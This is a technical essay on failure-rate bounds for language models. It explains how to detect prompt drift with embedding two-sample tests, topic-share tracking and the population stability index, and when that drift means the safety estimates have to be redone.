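# Detecting drift in deployment prompts to decide when failure-rate estimates must be redone

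## What a failure-rate bound assumes about future prompts

A failure-rate bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence, on the share of prompts to which a language model responds with a defined failure. Developers can measure this bound before release by collecting a test sample of prompts and running the model on it. A person or another model then decides whether each response is a failure, such as leaking a password or deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. The developers calculate the bound from the number of failures in the sample.

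After release, the model receives traffic, meaning the prompts that users and other programs send it. Traffic changes when new customers arrive, a company connects the model to its database, or students go on holiday. Prompt drift is a change in the distribution of traffic relative to the test sample, with the model unchanged. Because the bound covers only prompts like those in the sample, some kinds of drift can make it false if they are large enough. The developer then needs a re-evaluation, which replaces the old bound using new testing or a new calculation from existing tests. People disagree about when to re-evaluate because they disagree about what the original bound assumed.

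### From zero failures to an upper bound

Suppose the developer tests n prompts and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because a finite test can easily miss rare failures. We therefore want to know how large p could be before finding no failures would be surprising.

One prompt passes with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

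(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. A clean test of 1,000 prompts gives a bound of 3 in 1,000, and one of 100,000 gives 3 in 100,000. At other confidence levels, only the numerator changes (for 99% it is 4.6).

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) lists Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) as the classical sources for bounds of this type. In an early medical use, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Some surgeons had relied on such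 a series to call their technique the method of choice.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. The chance that this particular model is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think that people making such estimates should use that knowledge. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent causes no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, although the older agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from a prior distribution centred on the older agent's risk, they arrive at 0.11%. A developer could likewise get a tighter bound by starting from its previous model's record, but that record comes from even older traffic,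 so the approach depends more on the assumption that prompts stay the same.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many test runs. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that certifying a rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion runs without a failure. For language models, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an exact upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million for pairs of model and question template that produced no failure within the testing budget. Most evaluations are too small to support bounds this low. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

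### Independence and a fixed distribution

The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times. That step is valid only if the prompts are independent and every prompt, in the test and afterwards, comes from the same distribution.

Independence fails when failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review why this happens in ordinary software: successive inputs stay in a region that triggers a fault, or one failure corrupts the program's internal state and makes the next more likely. Conversations with a language model have the same structure, since each turn builds on the last. Suppose 100,000 test prompts come from 10,000 conversations of ten turns each. If the turns of a conversation always pass or fail together, the developer has only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 100,000. In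 some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, assuming independence is harmless or even cautious, but a developer can only know which case applies by examining how the test prompts depend on one another. Sampling one prompt per conversation avoids much of the problem.

The rule of three also assumes that the developer fixed the sample size n in advance. Ray and Thakkar note that anyone who keeps testing and stops once the interval first looks satisfactory will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that stay valid however often the developer looks at the results. These bounds apply to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet found.

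Careful sampling can more or less secure independence, but no sampling before release can secure the assumption about future prompts, because those prompts do not exist yet. The literature mostly just stipulates this assumption. Jones and colleagues set the evaluation distribution equal to the deployment distribution, and note in a footnote that beta-test data can partly close the gap between the two but does not address shifts over time. Li and colleagues sample from a fixed target distribution, with an extension that lets the test tasks differ from that target in a known way. Ray and Thakkar state that their guarantee is conditional on the input distribution, and leave uncertainty about that distribution to future work. These choices are reasonable for papers about testing, but each guarantee stops applying once traffic differs from what the developer assumed.

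### The failure rate as a sum over topics

How much a change in traffic matters depends on which prompts become more common. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the standard definition from software reliability engineering, in which the probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. Two people who give identical software different inputs can therefore experience very different reliability.

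Nobody can list every possible prompt, so in practice one groups them. Call the groups topics. The topic share s is the fraction of traffic that falls in one topic, and f is the failure rate on prompts of that topic. With K topics the overall failure rate is

F = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_K f_K

The prompts in each group should be similarly difficult. If a topic mixes easy prompts with hard ones, its failure rate will change whenever their proportions change, and the formula will hide that drift inside f. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same kind of partition for systems of several language models, says that inputs within a group should be interchangeable in difficulty and suggests building the groups from features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence.

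Each topic's share of prompts matters only if topics fail at different rates, and the evidence suggests they do. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that failures were spread roughly evenly over some details of a question, such as the names in it, but heavily concentrated on a few values of certain numbers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested safety prompts three times each on several models. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three attempts failed, and the failures that did occur were concentrated in a small subset of prompts. Three attempts are too few to show that the remaining prompts are safe.

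The formula also separates prompt drift from other causes of a changed failure rate. Write s′ and f′ for the values after launch. For each topic, the change in its contribution to F is

s′f′ − sf = (s′ − s)f + s′(f′ − f)

The term (s′ − s)f is the effect of changed shares. The term s′(f′ − f) is the effect of changes in the failure rate within a topic. These changes can come from an update to the model, a new version of a search tool that the model calls, a stricter definition of failure, or a new grader that catches errors the old one missed. In the last two cases, the model's responses may not have changed. Drift within an overly broad topic also contributes to this term, which is a good reason to keep topics narrow.

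If only the topic shares have changed, the developer can reuse the topic failure rates from the original test because they still hold. A change to the model makes that evidence out of date, even if traffic has stayed exactly the same. More generally, Zhao says that a change in software, configuration or environment can invalidate a reliability claim. A developer that monitors only prompts will miss most such changes.

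The causes are hard to distinguish using only the overall failure rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using a uniform sample of real traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Inconsistencies in the simulation distorted the forecasts more than the shift in prompts did, and the two errors sometimes partly cancelled. The overall rate can therefore stay steady even when the underlying causes change a lot.

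### The tool-use example

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. A model receives two kinds of prompt. In tool-use prompts, the user asks the model to operate other software, such as by editing files or sending messages. These make up 1% of traffic, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. It fails on one in a million of all other prompts. After launch, tool use grows to 5% of traffic. Neither the model nor its failure rate on either kind of prompt changes.

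| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share at test | Failures per 100,000 prompts at test | Share after launch | Failures per 100,000 prompts after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.0 | 5% | 5.0 |
| All others | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Overall | | | 1.1 | | 5.1 |

The developer knows none of these failure rates. It tests 100,000 independent prompts drawn from pre-launch traffic, where the expected number of failures is 1.1. The probability of seeing none is (1 − 0.000011)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one third. If it sees none, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. That bound is true at the time of the test, when the actual rate is 1.1 in 100,000, but becomes false once tool use reaches 5% and the rate is 5.1 in 100,000. On a service with a million prompts a day, failures would rise from about 11 a day to about 51.

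A clean test is not especially unlucky here. If the test had produced exactly one failure, the exact 95% bound would have been about 4.7 in 100,000, and the new rate would exceed that too. Roughly seven in ten such tests would produce zero or one failure.

The developer could not have seen the danger in its own results either. The sample contains about 1,000 tool-use prompts, which should produce one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they produce none. With no failures on either kind of prompt, the developer cannot tell from the data that tool use is riskier. Failure rates this low are realistic. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate failure probabilities down to about one in 100,000 for fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen3-8B, and say that measuring them directly can take hundreds of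 thousands of runs.

### What could reopen the estimate

To notice growth in tool use, a developer has to compare current traffic with the test sample, but raw text is awkward to compare. Most methods therefore begin with an embedding, a vector that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Requests to edit a file and to delete a file get nearby vectors, while a question about medieval poetry gets one far from both. The developer can then measure distances between old and new prompts, or sort prompts into topics and track each topic's share of traffic.

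Any such monitor will sometimes raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when the change it tests for has not occurred. The average run length is the mean number of prompts between false alarms when nothing has changed. At a million prompts a day, an average run length of ten million means a false alarm about every ten days. Detection delay is the number of prompts, or the time, between a change and the alarm. For a given method, raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

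What counts as a false alarm depends on the kind of change being monitored. The old bound carries over if the prompt distribution stays the same, but it can also hold when the distribution changes. For example, if cooking questions replace poetry questions and the model fails once in a million on either, the prompts have changed a lot but F has not. A harmful shift is a change in traffic that raises the failure rate above a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is set at the bound of 3 in 100,000, growth in tool use from 1% to 2% is drift but not a harmful shift, because it raises the rate only to 2.1 in 100,000. Growth to 5% is harmful because it pushes the rate above the tolerance.

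There are three main views on what should trigger re-evaluation. Some would re-evaluate as soon as the prompts have measurably changed, because the bound was derived for the old distribution and nobody has tested the model on the new one. Others would wait for evidence that failures have increased beyond the tolerance, because most drift is harmless and re-evaluation takes substantial resources. A third group would use the original results for each topic to recalculate the bound for the new mix of prompts, and test again only on topics with too few results to give a useful bound.

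## Testing whether the prompts have changed: distances between embeddings

The most direct way to decide when to redo a failure-rate bound is to compare recent prompts with the test prompts. The developer embeds a sample of recent traffic, measures its distance from the test sample, and re-evaluates if the distance is too large. Measuring the distance doesn't require grading any responses. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* that many deployments have no quick source of user feedback or human judgement, so a shift in the inputs may be the earliest warning available.

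When failures are rare, comparing prompts can reveal a change much sooner than grading responses. Once tool use grows from 1% to 5% of traffic in our example, the model fails on 5.1 prompts in 100,000, so a grader would read about 20,000 responses, on average, to find one failure. But among 1,000 prompts, about 50 would involve tool use, compared with the 10 the developer would expect from the test sample. Chance would almost never produce that gap, but the developer will only see it if its method distinguishes tool use from other prompts.

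The other argument is that a changed distribution removes the evidence for the bound, even if no one has seen the bound broken. A rule that responds to any change in prompts also works when the developer doesn't know which topic is risky, as in the example. Waiting for failures would mean that users suffer them first.

### A two-sample test, step by step

Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. We have a test sample drawn from a distribution P and a sample of current traffic drawn from a distribution Q, and we test the null hypothesis that P and Q are the same.

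The developer first fixes an embedding model, including its version and the way it shortens long texts. The developer then draws prompts at random from the test sample and from a recent window of traffic, preferably one per conversation so that the draws are independent. Finally, the developer embeds both sets of prompts with this model and computes a distance between the two sets of vectors.

The distance between two finite samples is almost never exactly zero, so the developer needs a threshold, which a permutation test can supply. The developer pools all the prompts, shuffles the labels "test" and "current" at random, and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. Under the null hypothesis the labels carry no information, so the shuffled distances show what chance alone produces. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000,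 or 1.3%, because the real labelling counts as one of the possible labellings. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test would raise the alarm.

Shuffling requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it requires the prompts to be independent. If the samples contain whole conversations, prompts from the same conversation resemble each other. Shuffling prompts one at a time breaks up these clusters, which makes the shuffled distances too small and produces too many false alarms. In that case, the developer should shuffle whole conversations instead.

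### Maximum mean discrepancy

According to *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), existing kernel tests differ mainly in the distance they compute and how they set the threshold. The standard distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues set out in full in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012).

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how quickly it falls, and many people set it to the median distance between points in the pooled samples. Let x and x′ be independent draws from P, and y and y′ independent draws from Q. Then

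MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set of prompts, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The developer estimates this result by replacing each expectation with an average over pairs of prompts, without comparing any prompt with itself. This estimate is unbiased, so it can be slightly negative when the true value is zero.

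For the kernel above, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. With enough prompts, the test will therefore detect any change in the prompts that alters the distribution of their embeddings.

Geometrically, the kernel maps each prompt to a point in a larger space, and MMD is the distance between the average points of P and Q. The name comes from a third, equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference in mean value between P and Q among all functions within a certain limit of roughness. The function that achieves this maximum is high where test prompts are denser and low where current prompts are denser. The developer can read the prompts where it is lowest to find out which kinds of prompt have become more common.

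The main practical drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of prompts. Comparing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others involves about two million distinct pairs, and comparing 100,000 with 100,000 involves about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues offer a version whose computation grows in proportion to the sample size, but it needs more data for the same accuracy.

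### Classifiers, bins and neighbours

The developer can also train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half to measure accuracy. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 1,000 held-out prompts, half from each period, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so an accuracy above roughly 53% is evidence of drift.

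The classifier's probabilities also help estimate the density ratio, or likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a kind of prompt is in current traffic as in the test sample. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the odds a classifier assigns to one sample over the other equal this ratio, up to a known constant. If the two samples are the same size and a well-calibrated classifier gives a prompt a 90% chance of being recent, prompts like it have become nine times as common.

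Gupta and colleagues instead sort embeddings into bins. They run k-means clustering on the baseline embeddings, which divides them into k bins, each with a central point, and keep those points fixed. Each new text goes into the bin whose central point is nearest to its embedding. This gives one histogram for the baseline texts and one for the new texts. They compare the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each histogram lies from the average of the two. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no bin in common.

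They tested six ways of turning text into vectors on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They created drift in the first two collections by over- or under-sampling chosen categories, and compared later years of the reviews with 2006 and 2007. Word2Vec, an older method that embeds single words, responded poorly to drift. Two OpenAI embedding models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did well throughout, though none was always best. Adding more clusters helped little beyond six to ten.

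That last result may not hold for small topics. In the newsgroup test of cluster numbers, 60% of the production texts came from one category, and ten bins are enough to detect a change that large. With ten bins, a topic that makes up 1% of traffic will probably share its bin with others. If tool use had its own bin, growth from 1% to 5% of traffic would give a divergence of 0.011 bits. If it shared a bin with other prompts that made up 9% of traffic at test time, the divergence would be only about 0.002 bits.

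Gupta and colleagues also describe a real deployment on the monitoring platform of Fiddler AI, where most of them work. Over two and a half months, the system compared 1.3 million new search queries from an online design service with a baseline of 500,000. In the fifth week the daily divergence rose and stayed up. Most of the rise came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and was caused by a change in how the service's data pipeline handled such queries. The monitor detected a real difference and helped people find its source, but the case does not show whether any model performed worse.

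A more recent test, from *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), pools the two samples, finds the k nearest neighbours of every reference prompt, and counts how many of these neighbours also belong to the reference sample. If the samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, about half should, and the share will be higher if the distributions have separated. The test takes less computation than MMD when the reference sample is small compared with the new one, because it finds neighbours only for the reference prompts.

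On artificial data with 250 points per side, MMD was better at detecting a shift in the mean, and ASK-NN was better at detecting a change in spread. Zakharov and colleagues then compared abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-4. Their formula for the threshold gave unreliable false-alarm rates on the embeddings of these abstracts, but setting it by shuffling labels brought the rate close to the intended 5%. This is a good reason to use permutation thresholds even where a faster formula exists. Zakharov and colleagues did not test prompts from different periods, and the difference between human and machine writing may be much easier to detect than ordinary prompt drift.

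MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text, gives a score instead of a test result. It also sorts embeddings into bins, producing a histogram for each set of texts. It then mixes the two histograms in varying proportions and measures how far each histogram diverges from each mixture. These pairs of divergences, once rescaled, trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The score is near 1 when the two sets of texts are alike and near 0 when they have little in common.

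*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports MAUVE scores for samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. Pairs of samples from different periods averaged 0.54, compared with 0.96 for pairs of random samples from the whole collection. The 0.54 should be compared with 0.96 rather than 1, because even samples from the same source score below 1. A developer using MAUVE needs to compute its own baseline, with the same embedding model and sample size it uses to compare periods. Even with a baseline, a score of 0.54 doesn't measure what fraction of prompts has changed.

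### How often the tests find a change

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an early comparison of these methods, applied artificial shifts to image-recognition datasets and recorded which tests detected them. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. The study varied the strength of each shift, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of new images available, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

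The best method ran the images through a classifier already trained to label them and tested each of the classifier's outputs separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected 51% of all the simulated shifts with 200 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. MMD detected at most 61% with 1,000 images, the largest sample it was run on because of the computation required. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images, but 67% with 10,000.

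Detection rates depended heavily on the share of images affected. With 1,000 new images, the best method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one in ten. MMD detected 78% and 44%. The weakness on partial shifts carries over to language models because it follows from the mathematics, but the percentages don't, since images aren't prompts and adding noise to a photograph is not much like gaining a new customer.

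### Why a small topic barely registers

Let A be the distribution of prompts in one topic and B the distribution of all the others. If the topic's share at test was s, the test distribution is

P = sA + (1 − s)B

Suppose the share then rises by δ at the expense of the rest, and the prompts within A and within B stay the same. Current traffic is

Q = (s + δ)A + (1 − s − δ)B

Write μ for the average point of a distribution in the kernel's space. Averages of mixtures are mixtures of averages, so μ_P = sμ_A + (1 − s)μ_B, and likewise for Q. Subtracting one from the other leaves

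μ_Q − μ_P = δ(μ_A − μ_B)

MMD is the length of this difference. Hence

MMD(P, Q) = δ × MMD(A, B)

When tool use grows from 1% to 5% of prompts, δ is 0.04, so MMD is 0.04 times the distance between tool-use prompts and all others. The squared MMD, which Rabanser and colleagues and some others call MMD, is 0.0016 times the square of that distance. The random error in the squared estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Detecting this growth therefore takes about 1/0.0016, or 625, times as many prompts as distinguishing a sample of tool-use prompts from a sample of other prompts. If 20 prompts per sample were enough for that comparison, detecting the growth would take about 12,500 per sample.

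Other measures are diluted in the same way. The table gives their true values for equal numbers of prompts on each side, assuming the embeddings perfectly separate tool use from other prompts. D is the MMD between tool use and the rest.

| Measure | No change | Tool use grows from 1% to 5% | Test sample has no tool use, traffic has nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 0.04 D | D |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50% | 52% | 100% |
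| Jensen–Shannon divergence, tool use in its own bin | 0 bits | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Share of a test prompt's neighbours that are test prompts | 50% | 50.7% | 100% |

Even the best classifier reaches only 52% accuracy, because 97% of the pooled prompts are not tool use and look the same whichever period they come from. The developer would need about 5,000 held-out prompts to have an 80% chance of recognising that 52% is better than guessing. Counting tool-use prompts directly works far better, since a sample of 500 prompts from each period would contain about 5 from the old period and 25 from the new one.

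Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit cases where only a tenth of the data is anomalous. It would help with a new kind of prompt absent from the test sample, but not here, because the test sample already included tool-use prompts and each new one looks ordinary.

The change in the failure rate follows the same formula as MMD. It equals δ times the difference between the two topics' failure rates, which is 0.04 × 1 in 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. This increase alone is larger than the bound of 3 in 100,000. Both MMD and the change in the failure rate shrink in proportion to δ, but the failure rate can still exceed its bound when the distance is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The distance also does not depend on risk. If poetry had grown by 4 points instead, and poetry were equally far from the remaining prompts, MMD would be the same but the failure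 rate would not rise.

### Significant differences that do not matter

A larger sample makes drift easier to detect, but the test can then also flag changes that barely affect the failure rate. Suppose the developer compares its 100,000 test prompts with a day's traffic of one million, and cooking questions have gone from 5.0% to 5.2%. A simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value below 1%. Even if the model failed on cooking questions as often as it does on tool use, the increase would add only 2 failures per million prompts. The model actually fails on them no more often than on anything else outside tool use, so the true effect is practically zero.

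At this scale almost every comparison will be statistically significant. Two periods never have exactly the same distribution of prompts. Monday's prompts differ from Sunday's, and both differ from those in the school holidays. A p-value therefore mostly reflects whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference. Even supposedly random splits can fail such tests. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset. Many of the most distinctive images were sixes drawn at a slightly different angle. For the sixes alone the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the shift did not harm the classifier. In another dataset, they trained on objects seen from one side and tested on the same objects seen from the other. The test again detected a shift, but accuracy held up.

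The developer should therefore set its threshold on the size of the distance and use significance only to rule out noise. To choose the threshold, it can measure the distances between ordinary days before launch, including weekends, and raise the alarm only when the distance to current traffic is larger than nearly all of them. This prevents alarms about routine variation, but an unusually large distance may still be harmless.

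The developer can also work backwards from a change that would matter. They add tool-use prompts to a copy of the test sample until these make up 5% of it, then check how large the distance becomes and how often the test detects the change. Gupta and colleagues created drift in a similar way to compare embedding models. I think this is the more useful exercise of the two because it would expose the dilution problem before launch, although it only covers topics that somebody thought to try.

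If the failure rate were a smooth function of the embedding, the definition of MMD implies that the overall failure rate could change by at most C × MMD, where C is an upper limit on the function's roughness, measured by the kernel's norm. Nobody knows C for a deployed language model. It would be very large if failures depended on a single digit or permission, and C × MMD would then be too loose a limit to show that the failure rate was still below 3 in 100,000.

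### When the embedding model changes

All of these methods assume that the same text always gets the same vector. A new version of the embedding model breaks this assumption. If the developer stored vectors for the test sample in January and embeds June's traffic with an updated model, the two sets may lie far apart even if users are typing identical prompts. A permutation test will then detect a difference caused by the model update rather than by a change in traffic.

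Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, show how badly tools built on old embeddings can fail. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, then added noise to the embeddings of new comments. Performance fell from 85% to 50%, where 50% is guessing, and 72% of the errors were made with high confidence. A system that sorts prompts into topics by their embeddings could similarly assign prompts to the wrong topics without any drop in confidence.

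Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused this collapse as tiny, equivalent to turning each vector by about one degree, but that seems wrong for their main type of noise. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to about 0.6 of the length of the original vector, which turns it by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently from simulated noise. The experiment is stronger evidence that such tools can fail than that the smallest update will make them fail.

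The choice of embedding model can also affect how much drift a developer sees. Seegmiller and Preum embed prompts with the language model under study, to capture how that model represents them. Over the same set of time gaps, one of their scores, on which 0.5 means no shift, averaged 0.496 with Llama3-8B, which suggests almost no drift, and 0.405 with Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests a clear change. With this approach, the embeddings also change each time the developer updates the model.

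If the developer has kept the text of its test prompts, it can embed both samples again with the new version of the embedding model and recompute the threshold. As a check, it can embed the same prompts with the old and new versions, since any distance between the results must come from the embedding model. If privacy rules or short retention periods prevent it from keeping users' text, it should keep the old embedding model running until it has collected a new reference sample.

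### What the vectors leave out

An embedding compresses a text into a fixed number of values, so different prompts can have nearly the same vector. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can shift while their compressed representation stays the same, but speculate that this is very unlikely unless somebody is trying to cause it. Some users of language models do try, for instance by wording a harmful request like a routine one. Embeddings also can't distinguish between two people who send the same question about disabling an alarm system, one to repair it and the other to break in, because the difference in intent doesn't appear in the text.

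Embedding distances can also miss changes in small details. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that failures were concentrated on a few values of certain numbers in the prompts. Two arithmetic questions that differ in one number have nearly the same embedding, so a shift towards the failure-prone values could leave every distance in this section almost unchanged.

Embeddings can miss changes in long prompts. Many embedding models accept only a limited length of text, and those that take a whole document still represent it with one vector. An instruction hidden on page 40 of an attached contract may barely change that vector. Embedding only the first message of each conversation, as Seegmiller and Preum do with WildChat, leaves out all later turns.

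Tool access may be the most serious omission, because it isn't part of the user's text. "Clear out my old messages" is a harmless request when the model can only give advice. Once a company connects the model to its mail server, the same request can lead to the loss of thousands of emails. If the developer embeds only what users type, the distance between the two periods is zero. The developer can detect such changes by logging the available tools and permissions with every prompt, along with the prompt's length and the number of earlier turns, and comparing those records directly between the test sample and current traffic.

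## Tracking topic shares and the population stability index

A developer can also sort prompts into named topics and track each topic's share of traffic. If tool use grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, for example, the developer knows which prompts to test next. An embedding distance alone would show only that the prompts had changed. A model can do the sorting, so analysts can work from counts without reading users' messages.

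Topic shares reveal only changes between topics, and the developer usually has to choose the topics before knowing which prompts are risky.

### Fixed labels or clusters

One way to measure topic shares is to have a model label messages using a fixed set of categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) did this for one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans. After an internal tool removed personal details, a model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as "Translation" or "Create an Image". The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. Nobody on the research team read the messages. The team checked the labels by comparing the model's choices with people's on public WildChat conversations.

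When a new kind of use appears, the labelling model has to fit it into an existing category. The ChatGPT scheme includes "Other" and "Unclear", and growth in either could be a warning. But a new use can also be labelled as a more specific topic. For example, if users start asking the model to send emails through a connected account, the labelling model might put these requests under "Personal Writing or Communication", together with requests to draft an email. That topic's share might barely move while its failure rate rises.

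Clustering avoids the need to list topics in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built partly to discover uses it had not anticipated. Clio uses a model to summarise what each conversation is about, embeds the summaries, groups them by k-means, and has a model name each group. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

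With Clio, a new use can form its own cluster if enough people share it. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. It also instructs its models to omit private information and has another model audit the cluster summaries. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations, but they offer no formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this kind of output.

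The minimum size also limits what a developer can see. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example. In a run of 100,000, that minimum would hide any use below 0.05% of traffic. If the model failed on one in 50 of those hidden prompts, they would add one failure per 100,000 prompts and nearly double the original failure rate in our example.

Clusters are also harder to compare over time. If the developer clusters January's prompts and June's prompts separately, the boundaries between topics will differ, and a topic may seem to grow because its boundary moved. Clustering both periods together solves this. Assigning June's prompts to January's clusters also solves it, but then new uses don't get their own clusters.

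I think it's best to use fixed labels for routine comparisons and occasionally cluster the prompts labelled "Other", along with those in any topic that has grown. When the clustering reveals a new topic, the developer can add a label for it and relabel the test sample, if they have kept the sample's text.

Labelling errors affect small topics most. Suppose the labelling model recognises 90% of tool-use prompts but also mislabels 2% of all other prompts as tool use. If the true share is s, the measured share is 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s). Growth from 1% to 5% then looks like growth from 2.9% to 6.4%. A new labelling model would have different error rates, so a developer who switches models should relabel both samples.

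### How the index works

The population stability index (PSI) combines the changes in all the topic shares into one number. Let s be a topic's share of the test sample and s′ its share of current traffic. With K topics,

PSI = (s′₁ − s₁) ln(s′₁/s₁) + … + (s′_K − s_K) ln(s′_K/s_K)

The ratio s′/s is the density ratio for the topic. The two factors in a topic's term are both positive if its share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk, so every topic whose share has changed adds to PSI. PSI is zero only when no share has changed.

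The logarithm gives more weight to changes in small topics. A topic that grows from 1% to 5% adds 0.064 to the PSI, while one that grows from 41% to 45% adds 0.004. This makes PSI better suited to our problem than a measure that adds up percentage points.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show that PSI is the same quantity as the Jeffreys divergence, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. They compare it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for small changes is about one eighth of PSI if both use natural logarithms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while PSI has no upper limit. They prefer PSI for monitoring because it is more sensitive.

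That sensitivity becomes a problem when a topic was absent from the test sample and now makes up, say, 1% of traffic, because PSI is then infinite. A common remedy is to replace the zero with a small share, but the result depends on the share chosen. The new topic contributes 0.046 to PSI if the replacement is 0.01%, and 0.076 if it is 0.0005%, which is half a prompt in 100,000. The developer would do better to treat a new topic as a separate alarm, since the original test contains no evidence about it.

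### Thresholds from credit scoring

PSI became popular in banking. Banks use scorecards to predict which borrowers will default, but may have to wait a year to learn whether the predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks meanwhile check whether current customers resemble those in the data used to build the scorecard. A developer waiting for rare failures is in a similar position.

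By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means that the population is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank must rebuild the scorecard. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the thresholds in an example without tying them to sample size or to a particular size of shift. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Sudjianto and Burakov give different customary values, 0.02 and 0.10.

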